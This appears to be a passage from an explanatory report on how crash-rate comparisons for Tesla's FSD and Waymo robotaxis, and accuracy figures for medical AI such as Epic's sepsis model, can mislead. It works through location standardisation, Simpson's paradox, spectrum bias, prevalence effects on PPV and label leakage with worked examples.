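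The method also assumes that other Americans drive about the same share of their miles on highways, roughly 42% based on these three figures. If the true share were 30%, and other roads were still three times as dangerous, the national highway rate would be 0.60 per million miles and FSD's highway multiple would fall from 5.9 to about 5.4. If the share were 42% but other roads were only 2.3 times as dangerous as highways, the ratio Waymo found for fatal crashes in large urban areas, the multiple would rise to about 7.3. Both errors are smaller than the roughly threefold error from counting tow-away crashes in the baseline.

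Tesla defends the proportions by pointing to the size of its fleet, which has more than three million cars in every state combined. A large fleet makes the proportions precise, but Tesla owners may still not be typical. Tesla treats its pre-2014 cars as a fair stand-in for the average American car, yet Koopman notes that away from highways these cars went 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with 505,000 for the national estimate. Koopman suggests that Tesla's drivers may be better, their surroundings safer or their crashes under-reported. The tow-away baseline could also explain some of the gap.

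Koopman also objects that Tesla's safety page doesn't clearly define "highway". The word covers some of the safest roads in America and some of the most dangerous. In Pennsylvania, state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times the fatality rate of the Turnpike, the state's toll motorway. The European dossier restricts the term to limited-access roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. If the safety page uses the same definition, most of this objection no longer applies.

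### Waymo's adjustment for location

Waymo at first compared its cars with the average human driver in each county. But robotaxis go where their passengers want to go, often dense districts with many crashes. Researchers and members of the public asked how this affected the results, according to the release notes to Waymo's safety data (Waymo, 2025). In October 2024, Waymo began to adjust for location.

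The method comes from Chen and colleagues, all of whom work for Waymo. An invented city with two districts is enough to show how it works:

| | Human miles | Human crashes | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 20 million | 160 | 8 | 6 million |
| Suburbs | 80 million | 160 | 2 | 4 million |
| Whole city | 100 million | 320 | 3.2 | 10 million |

Suppose the robotaxis crash 14 times, or 1.4 times per million miles. Compared with the city average of 3.2, that is a reduction of 56%. But people drive only a fifth of their miles in the centre, while the robotaxis drive three fifths of theirs there. The adjustment keeps the human crash rate for each district and weights it by the robotaxis' miles:

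(6 × 8 + 4 × 2) ÷ 10 = 5.6

This is the crash rate human drivers would have had if they had spread their driving across the city as the robotaxis did. Statisticians call this technique standardisation. The robotaxis' crash rate was 75% lower than the benchmark of 5.6. If they had driven all their miles in the suburbs, the benchmark would have been 2, and the same 14 crashes would have meant a reduction of only 30%.

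Chen and colleagues use map squares of about 1.27 square kilometres instead of two districts. They place each police-reported crash from 2022 in its square. To estimate human mileage, they multiply the length of each stretch of road by its average daily traffic, and they split the mileage of any stretch that crosses several squares among those squares. They divide crashes by miles to get a human rate for each square, then weight each rate by the miles Waymo drove there. The comparison covers 21.9 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, up to June 2024.

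In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the benchmark for police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. It raised the same benchmark by 21% in Los Angeles and 14% in Phoenix. The benchmark for serious injuries rose 47% in San Francisco and did not clearly change in Los Angeles.

A restricted operating domain can push the correction in the opposite direction. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with fewer crashes per mile than the rest of the city. The adjusted benchmark was then below the city average, so a citywide baseline would have made Waymo look safer because it drove in an easier area. The benchmark rose above the average as the service spread to the busy northeast. Near Phoenix, Waymo's first fleet drove only in Chandler, where the adjustment was 1%, compared with 14% for the later fleet that also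 covered the downtown area. Because the adjustment depends on where the fleet drives, Chen and colleagues recalculate the benchmark as the fleet moves and call it "dynamic".

When Waymo adopted the adjustment, its benchmark for injury crashes rose by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, and its airbag benchmark rose by 18%. If the adjustment still raises the injury benchmark by 29%, Waymo's current 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 77% without it. Removing the correction for unreported crashes as well would lower the reduction to about 66%.

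There is reason for caution when a company's adjustment improves its own results, but outsiders can repeat Waymo's calculation or leave the adjustment out. Waymo publishes the human crashes, the human miles and its own miles for each map square, and it still offers the comparison with the unadjusted benchmark for download. Within a single square, Waymo's cars may still use busier or quieter streets than other drivers do. Outsiders can't refine the adjustment much, because the traffic data omit many minor streets and the recorded crash locations are imprecise.

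### Night driving, drunk drivers and storms

Waymo's main benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this in San Francisco, where a 2016 study had estimated traffic at different hours. Waymo's cars drove 40.5% of their miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Adjusting the human benchmark to match Waymo's hours raised it by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for airbag crashes, so the unadjusted benchmark makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should.

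*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses commercial traffic data for four counties to match miles by place, hour and weekday together, rather than testing hours and places separately. This gave a benchmark crash rate 41% to 71% higher than the ordinary average. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than this benchmark, 86% fewer airbag crashes and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. These reductions are close to those on Waymo's main page, which cover a longer period and adjust only for location.

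Matching miles by hour compares robotaxis after midnight with people who are crashing more often, partly because it is dark but also because more of them are drunk or tired. Waymo estimates that 189 of the 359 injury crashes its cars avoided in this study would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. That estimate is fair if each robotaxi replaces a typical driver at that hour, but it would exaggerate the benefit to a sober passenger who would otherwise have driven home carefully.

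Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on the status quo, which includes drunk drivers. It adds that a benchmark for sober drivers would require estimating how many miles people drive sober, which is difficult. Waymo also says a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers could be informative, but no public data would support one across the same range of crashes.

Neither side of Waymo's comparison includes snow, but the human benchmark covers the whole year, including storms that people drive through. Chen and colleagues report that Waymo's cars stop operating when rain, fog or blowing sand passes certain limits. This difference probably favours Waymo, but only slightly, because such weather is rare in its cities. If people drove 1% of their miles in storms at twice the usual risk, removing those miles would lower the benchmark by about 1%. Nobody has the mileage data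 to calculate the real figure.

### Freeway miles

Waymo's treatment of freeways is less clear. Its human benchmark covers only surface streets, which have more crashes per mile than freeways. If Waymo's total includes freeway miles, the comparison measures some easier driving against a benchmark for harder driving. Waymo's cars have used freeways. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one that stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025.

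Waymo says it focuses on surface streets because its freeway mileage is limited, and it plans to report the two separately once it has enough data. But it doesn't say whether it removed freeway miles from its total of 271.3 million, all of which it uses to estimate that there were 841 fewer injury crashes. It also doesn't mention freeway miles in the release notes up to September 2025.

The effect is probably small. Suppose that a fifth of the miles were on freeways and that human drivers had 2.3 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, the same ratio as for fatal crashes. Adjusting the benchmark for this mix of roads would lower it from 3.77 to about 3.34 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 80% instead of 82%. The error would grow with the share of freeway miles. Waymo could remove the doubt by publishing its freeway and surface-street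 miles separately. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) already provides human crash benchmarks for both kinds of road.

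## Simpson's paradox and the mix of conditions

Separating freeways from surface streets matters because an overall crash rate combines driving on safer and more dangerous roads. If two fleets drive different mixes of roads, the gap between their overall rates can be wider or narrower than the gap on any one kind of road. In extreme cases, a system can crash more often than people on every kind of road and still have a lower overall rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it more broadly, as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when an analyst divides a population into subgroups.

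The paradox follows from the way an overall rate is calculated. Suppose a fleet drives only on highways and in cities. Its highway crashes equal its highway miles times its highway crash rate, and the same goes for cities. Adding the two and dividing by the total miles gives:

Overall rate = (highway share of miles × highway rate) + (city share of miles × city rate)

The overall rate is therefore an average of the rates in the strata, weighted by each stratum's share of miles. A fleet can lower its overall rate by driving more safely or by moving to easier roads, and readers can't tell from the overall rate alone which of these happened.

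### Worse on every road, yet safer overall

Consider an invented driving system that crashes 20% more often than people do, both on highways and in cities. Rates are in crashes per million miles:

| | Highway rate | City rate | Highway share of miles | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0.24 | 1.2 | 90% | 0.336 |
| People | 0.20 | 1.0 | 45% | 0.640 |

The overall rates come from the formula:

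System: 0.90 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.336

People: 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 1.0 = 0.640

The rate ratio is 0.336 ÷ 0.640 = 0.525, so the system appears to have a crash rate about 48% lower than people's. Both crash five times as often per mile in cities as on highways, but people drive more than half their miles in cities, while the system drives only a tenth of its miles there.

Standardisation, which Waymo uses to adjust for location, corrects this misleading comparison. If the system drove the same mix of roads as people, its rate would be 0.45 × 0.24 + 0.55 × 1.2 = 0.768, which is 20% higher than people's rate of 0.640. Crashes would therefore rise by a fifth if everyone switched to the system for their usual trips, although a transport official who believed the 48% figure might expect them to fall by almost half.

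A reversal like this can happen only if the strata differ in risk and the two groups have different mixes of strata. The two groups' ranges of rates must also overlap. If the system's rate on its most dangerous roads were lower than people's rate on their safest roads, no mix could make the system look worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables showed a full reversal. However, the simulations may not resemble real data, and analysts can divide their data in many ways. A difference in mix more often inflates or shrinks a gap without reversing it.

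### Tesla's four classes of road

Tesla's European dossier contains enough detail to measure this effect in a real comparison. The table shows major collisions in North America from January to October 2025 for FSD and for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Miles are in millions, and rates are per million miles.

| Road class | FSD collisions | FSD miles | FSD rate | Manual collisions | Manual miles | Manual rate | Reduction with FSD |
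|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 1,206 | 0.118 | 2,430 | 11,409 | 0.213 | 45% |
| Arterial roads | 29 | 201 | 0.144 | 1,153 | 2,511 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Busier town streets | 162 | 423 | 0.383 | 6,275 | 8,258 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Minor local roads | 49 | 82 | 0.597 | 2,810 | 2,812 | 0.999 | 40% |
| All roads | 382 | 1,912 | 0.200 | 12,668 | 24,990 | 0.507 | 61% |

The bottom row totals the collisions and miles across all road classes. The rate ratio is 0.200 ÷ 0.507 = 0.39, or 61% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD. But FSD drove a larger share of its miles on highways, the safest class.

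To standardise the comparison, we can keep FSD's rate on each class of road and weight it by the manually driven cars' share of miles there. This is this report's own calculation from Tesla's counts:

| Road class | Share of manual miles | FSD rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 45.7% | 0.118 | 0.054 |
| Arterial roads | 10.0% | 0.144 | 0.014 |
| Busier town streets | 33.0% | 0.383 | 0.127 |
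| Minor local roads | 11.3% | 0.597 | 0.067 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.262 |

On the same mix of roads as the manually driven cars, FSD would have had 0.262 major collisions per million miles, compared with 0.507 for manual driving. That is about 48% fewer (0.262 ÷ 0.507 = 0.52), instead of the 61% found without adjusting for the mix of roads.

FSD had the lower rate on all four classes of road, and most of its advantage remains after the adjustment. The difference in roads makes the advantage look bigger but does not reverse it. Applying the same adjustment to Tesla's minor collisions reduces FSD's advantage from 61% to 52%.

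The reverse calculation gives the manually driven cars FSD's mix of roads. They would then have had about 753 major collisions over FSD's 1,912 million miles. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer. The two answers differ slightly because FSD's advantage varies between road classes and each method weights the classes differently. At their actual overall rate, the manually driven cars would have had about 969 major collisions over that distance, so FSD's mix of roads alone would lower their collision rate by about 22%.

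Tesla's claim of seven times fewer major collisions than American drivers also combines all roads. If the 22% applied to American drivers too, the multiple would fall from seven to about 5.4. This estimate relies on the same assumption as Tesla's national highway average, that Tesla owners are typical in how their miles and risks vary between roads.

Using fewer classes of road makes the adjustment less effective. Tesla's public safety page uses only two, highways and all other roads. When the dossier's data are grouped this way, FSD had 45% fewer major collisions on highways and 55% fewer on other roads, but 61% fewer overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an amalgamation paradox, a more general version of Simpson's paradox in which the overall association falls outside the range of the associations in the individual groups.

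Standardising with these two classes gives a reduction of 53%, compared with 48% with all four. Two classes are not enough because the mix of roads away from highways also differs between FSD and manual driving. Arterial roads, the safest of the non-highway classes, made up 29% of FSD's miles away from highways and 18% of the manual ones. Minor local roads, the most dangerous class, made up 12% of FSD's and 21% of the manual ones. Dividing the four classes further could raise or lower the estimate, and Tesla's data don't allow adjustment for conditions such as traffic and weather.

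### Progress hidden by harder roads

A changing mix can also make a developer's progress look smaller than it is. From January to October 2024, FSD had 106 major collisions in 422 million miles, or 0.251 per million. In the same months of 2025, the rate fell about 20%, to 0.200 per million. But highways made up 68% of FSD's miles in 2024 and only 63% in 2025, so a larger share of its driving was on more dangerous roads.

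Weighting the 2025 rates by the 2024 mix removes this shift:

0.683 × 0.118 + 0.098 × 0.144 + 0.187 × 0.383 + 0.032 × 0.597 = 0.185

That is about 26% below the 2024 rate of 0.251. Tesla attributes the move away from highways to version 13 of the software, released at the end of 2024. If owners trust a new version enough to use it on harder roads, the overall crash rate will understate the improvement. If FSD's driving in 2025 had matched the mix of roads in manual driving, its overall rate would have been 0.262, about 4% higher than in 2024, with the same performance on each class of road. The mix of requests to an AI laboratory's models can shift in the same way.

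The 26% is still an average of changes that differ by class of road. FSD's rate of major collisions rose by 17% on highways but fell by 40% to 43% on each of the other three classes. The rise could easily be chance, since there were only 29 highway collisions in 2024, and Tesla's 95% range runs from a 21% fall to a 75% rise.

Tesla also argues that the highway increase wasn't specific to FSD, because the rates for manually driven cars rose too, but its data do not support a common upward trend on highways. For cars with active safety features, Tesla cites a 4.6% increase, which comes from a statistical model of the daily counts. Dividing the total collisions by the total miles in the same table gives a 0.8% decrease. Both changes are too small to mean much.

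### Checking a published average

Readers can also use the weighted-average formula to find problems in a company's figures. If there are only two strata, a reader can calculate the weights from the two strata's rates and the overall rate.

Goodall did this for Tesla's revised rates for driving without Autopilot. In 8 of the 11 quarters for which both versions exist, including the third quarter of 2019, the merged rate was impossible because it was higher than both of the old rates.

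In the other three quarters the arithmetic is possible, but the implied mix is strange. For the first quarter of 2020, the old rates were 44.1 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 64.1 without, and the merged rate was 61.3. The share of miles with the features on would have to be:

(64.1 − 61.3) ÷ (64.1 − 44.1) = 0.14

This means drivers who weren't using Autopilot would have driven about 86% of their miles without active safety features. Yet Tesla's automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive. Goodall also cites an inspection of cars brought in for servicing, which found 93% of 659 front crash prevention systems switched on. The 14% is approximate because Tesla revised some of its crash and mileage counts at the same time. However, moving crashes and miles between the groups could not explain the result, since that would leave the combined rate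 unchanged.

### Kidney stones

One of the best-known medical examples of Simpson's paradox comes from a study of kidney stone treatments by Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*. The study counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a form of keyhole surgery, succeeded in 289 of 350 patients (83%), and open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 (78%).

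Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, divide the same patients by the size of their stones:

| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Stones under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Larger or multiple stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than keyhole surgery for both small and large stones, but a lower one overall. According to Bottou's *Confounding*, doctors tried to avoid open surgery and its complications unless the stones were very large. About three quarters of the patients with small stones had keyhole surgery, and about three quarters of those with larger stones had open surgery. Large stones are harder to remove by either method, so open surgery had most of the difficult cases.

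Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had larger ones. Giving both treatments this mix almost exactly swaps the overall success rates:

Open surgery: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%

Keyhole surgery: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%

The table does not prove that open surgery was better, because it covers so few patients. A rough 95% range for the gap of 5.4 percentage points runs from about 1 point in favour of keyhole surgery to 12 points in favour of open surgery. The table is stronger evidence that keyhole surgery's overall lead could have come entirely from its easier cases.

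Bottou adds that other differences between the patients could matter. For example, the availability of an experienced surgeon might have influenced both the choice of treatment and its success, and adjusting for this could reverse the result again. A higher success rate would not settle the choice between treatments, because a patient might reasonably accept a slightly lower chance of success to avoid a major operation. The study's third treatment, which breaks up stones with shock waves, succeeded in 301 of 328 patients (92%), but this is also an overall rate and needs to be checked by stone size.

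### Choosing what to adjust for

It might seem from these examples that the strata are always more trustworthy than the total. They aren't, and the numbers alone can't tell an analyst which to use. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, argues that the answer depends on what caused what. Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses an invented drug trial in which patients were not assigned to treatment at random:

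| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug looks helpful overall but harmful to both men and women. In this case the separate results for men and women are the right ones, because men were more likely to take the drug and also more likely to recover whether or not they took it. The drug looks helpful overall because the people who took it were mostly men.

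Now suppose that the rows, with the same numbers, described patients' blood pressure after treatment, with "low" in place of "men" and "high" in place of "women". Then 30 of the 40 treated patients would have low blood pressure, compared with 10 of the 40 untreated ones. If the drug caused that difference, lowering blood pressure is one of the ways it helps people recover, and comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would leave out this benefit. The overall recovery rates, 50% with the drug and 40% without it, are then the right measure of its effect, provided that nothing else influenced both who took it and who recovered.

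An analyst should therefore adjust for conditions that influenced the choice of treatment and also affect the outcome, but not for the treatment's consequences when measuring its whole effect. Pearl's formal version, the back-door criterion, requires the analyst to choose variables that are not consequences of the treatment and that block every non-causal path between treatment and outcome. A common cause, such as sex in the drug example, creates such a path, and comparing men with men and women with women blocks it.

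Pearl proves that if an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup, it must also make it more likely in the whole population, unless the action changes the relative sizes of the subgroups. A full reversal seems strange because it appears to break this rule. For example, a drug cannot harm both men and women yet benefit people overall, because taking it does not change anyone's sex. The figures seem to describe such a drug only if we mistake a comparison between different groups of patients for the effect of the treatment.

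Tesla's comparison should adjust for the class of road, because drivers decide whether to use FSD partly based on the road they are on, and the road also affects the chance of a crash. But if FSD prevents crashes by leaving a longer gap to the car in front than people do, adjusting for that gap would hide part of its benefit.

Drivers may switch FSD on because they are tired, and using FSD may also keep drivers from becoming tired. An analyst could adjust for fatigue measured before the driver chose whether to use FSD, but adjusting for fatigue measured an hour later might remove part of the system's effect.

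A published medical example shows how easily the two roles can be confused. Bonovas and Piovani describe data from eight Dutch hospitals on urinary infections in patients who did or did not receive preventive antibiotics. Overall, 3.3% of patients with antibiotics were infected, compared with 4.6% of those without. But when the hospitals were divided by infection rate, patients with antibiotics were infected more often in both groups. The rates were 1.8% with antibiotics and 0.7% without in hospitals with infection rates up to 2.5%, and 13.3% and 6.5% in the others.

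Bonovas and Piovani treat the hospital as a confounder and prefer the divided data. That may be right, since hospitals differ in how sick their patients are. But the division uses the infection rate, the outcome the antibiotics are supposed to change. If the antibiotics worked, giving them to most patients could have moved a hospital into the low-rate group. Hospitals that reached that group without many antibiotics would tend to have healthier patients, which would make antibiotics look harmful. Dividing the patients by how sick they were on arrival would avoid this problem.

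Pearl warns that even adjusting only for things that happened before the treatment can create a bias that wasn't there before. Suppose two unrelated kinds of people join an online forum for Tesla owners: technology enthusiasts, who use FSD a lot, and people with dangerous commutes, who want advice. Members who aren't enthusiasts will mostly have dangerous commutes. Comparing FSD users with other drivers within the forum would therefore make manual driving look more dangerous than it is, even if everyone had joined years before buying FSD.

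The right adjustment also depends on the question. Tesla attributes FSD's move towards town streets in 2025 to the new software. The fall of 26% holds the mix of roads fixed, so it measures whether the software drove better on the same roads. To measure whether an average mile with FSD on became less likely to end in a major collision, the mix has to be left as it was, which gives a fall of 20%.

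## Which patients a medical AI is tested on

The mix of patients matters as much in a test of medical AI as it did for kidney stone surgery, where one treatment got most of the easy cases. The developer of an AI model often chooses the mix. The developer collects the records of past patients, decides which of them had the disease, runs the model on the records and calculates an AUC from the scores and the diagnoses.

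A hospital also needs to set a threshold, the score at which the model sends an alert. It can then calculate the model's sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease who trigger an alert) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease who don't). A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms.

### Clear-cut cases and healthy controls

Suppose a developer tests a cancer detector on scans of large tumours and scans of healthy volunteers. The detector may do very well, but doctors rarely need help telling these two groups apart. They need help with small tumours, and with cysts and scars that look like tumours. Statisticians call this problem spectrum bias, because the test leaves out the middle of the spectrum of illness. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* says such tests inflate sensitivity by using patients who are "the sickest of the sick",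 and specificity by using controls who are the "healthiest of the healthy".

The same article cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies. Studies that recruited patients and controls separately overestimated a test's diagnostic odds ratio threefold, compared with studies that recruited everyone from one group. This ratio combines sensitivity and specificity into one number. A threefold overestimate would make a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80% appear to have about 87% for both.

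The bias doesn't always occur. When *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a 2026 review of a laboratory test, left out the studies whose controls nobody had suspected of having the disease, the results barely changed.

An AUC is an average over pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without, so easy controls raise it directly. Suppose a model scores a patient with sepsis above a mildly ill patient 95% of the time, but above a seriously ill patient without sepsis only 70% of the time. If 80% of the controls are mildly ill, the AUC is:

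0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90

If only 20% of them are mildly ill, the same model has an AUC of 0.75.

Results from the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts were similar. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits and found an AUC of 0.89. But in 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75. That figure is more relevant than the 0.89 for a hospital deciding which newly admitted patients to watch, while the 0.89 is relevant for sorting every arriving patient.

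### Enriched test sets and false alarms

Developers have a good reason not to test for a rare disease on ordinary patients. If 1% of patients have the disease, a sample with 100 cases needs about 10,000 people, and somebody has to establish each person's true diagnosis. A developer can instead build an enriched test set, which has a larger share of cases than a hospital would see, such as 100 patients with the disease and 100 without. In *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues explain that they had to recruit children with and without hearing loss separately for a study of hearing tests at school entry, because hearing loss was so rare.

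Enrichment alone doesn't change the sensitivity, specificity or AUC, as long as the cases and the controls are each typical of their group. It does change the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are correct. If prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, then:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

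The table applies this to 10,000 patients and a model whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%:

| Prevalence | Correct alerts | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

A developer that tested its model on a group in which half the patients had the disease could truthfully report that 90% of alerts were correct. At a hospital where 1% of patients had the disease, 92% of the model's alerts would be false, even though its sensitivity and specificity were the same as in the test.

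*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that researchers can't calculate a positive predictive value (PPV) from separately chosen cases and controls, because they don't know how many patients the two groups came from. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can combine it with the reported sensitivity and specificity to calculate the PPV, but the result will still be wrong if spectrum bias has inflated either one.

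### Epic's sepsis model in other hospitals

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model uses a patient's electronic records to calculate a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic built it with data from three health care organisations, and the model's reported AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 also came from three sites.

By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model sent alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with an alert were sepsis cases.

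The gap came partly from the definition of sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients or hospitals.

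*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the outside tests of this version and found an AUC of 0.65, with a 95% range of 0.61 to 0.70. The AUC at each of the 11 sites was below Epic's range. But the results came from only three studies. One covered nine hospitals, and the other two were from Michigan and covered overlapping periods, so some hospital stays were probably counted twice.

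The AUC at these sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at two others, where 4% to 5% did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals with more patients who had cancer or several illnesses. A developer whose own sites had few such patients could honestly report a figure that would be too high for a cancer centre.

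Epic's other models don't always score much lower in outside tests than in Epic's own. For the Deterioration Index, which warns that a patient is getting worse, Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.79, compared with an average of 0.80 in Epic's results. For the End-of-Life Care Index, they found 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89. However, two of the three outside studies of that index covered only cancer patients, and the third, of more than 215,000 adults aged 65 or older, found 0.82. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to patients whose outcomes are harder to predict, rather than errors in Epic's calculations.

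### Scores from after treatment has begun

A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics hours before the patient meets the formal criteria. These orders go into the patient's record, where the model can use them. An alert sent after that point may be correct, but the doctor already suspects sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They scored the first version of Epic's model on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine in three ways:

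| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Kamran and colleagues call the underlying problem label leakage, because the model's inputs contain traces of the diagnosis it is supposed to predict. In 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment appeared before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

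Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop. The model also has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The method may also lower any model's AUC. It used each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and patients without sepsis often had days to reach a high score, while many sepsis patients had only a few hours.

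The definition of "treatment" is also strict, since it includes ordering a lactate test, which a doctor can do without being sure that a patient has sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues excluded only predictions made after an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55, which is still too low to be of much use.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in two county emergency departments in Houston. Of the patients with an alert, 31.4% had sepsis at some point in their hospital stay, but only 7.6% developed it in the six hours after the alert. The median warning time was zero minutes. The 7.6% figure is closer to what a doctor needs, though an advertisement could use the 31.4% figure instead.

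The model's easiest cases may be the ones doctors have already noticed. A different model, described in *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, caught 97.5% of the sepsis cases for which staff had started screening at triage, but only 76% of the others. A warning that comes before the formal onset of sepsis can still be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis.

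According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied to Kamran and colleagues that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes. That is possible, since even a poorly timed alert might prompt a nurse to check on a patient. Kamran and colleagues didn't measure patient outcomes, but they cite another study in which sepsis patients didn't get antibiotics sooner when the model was used.

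### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. For the comparison, the researchers chose a threshold at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

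| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC, per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity, per visit | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV, per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC, per prediction | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Alerts per correct alert, per prediction | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Epic's own AUC for this version was 0.83 to 0.86, so the developer's figure held up well. The new version also did better than the old one at every site and was less dependent on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found a larger fall, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they stopped counting scores at the first lactate test. Another measure of accuracy improved at the same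 time, so their cut-off may also have changed which patients they were comparing.

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. The highest value was far above the average from earlier outside tests. Differences in the patients studied may explain part of this gap. The 2026 study included people whom emergency departments sent home, while the 2021 study covered only admitted patients. The median visit lasted only about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where the new version did best.

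MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but Oregon had the highest PPV, because sepsis was three and a half times as common there. Putting MetroHealth's rounded figures into the formula gives:

(0.60 × 0.018) ÷ (0.60 × 0.018 + 0.04 × 0.982) = 22%

That is close to the 20% the researchers measured. If half the patients in a test set had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 94%.

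Sensitivity and specificity often change with prevalence. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version, without fine-tuning, in three Boston-area hospitals. PPV was lower in patients over 69 than in those under 34 (14% compared with 23%), even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. If only prevalence had differed, the formula would have given the older group a much higher PPV. But many older patients without sepsis were ill enough to set off an alert, and specificity was 68% in the older group, compared with 99% in the younger one.

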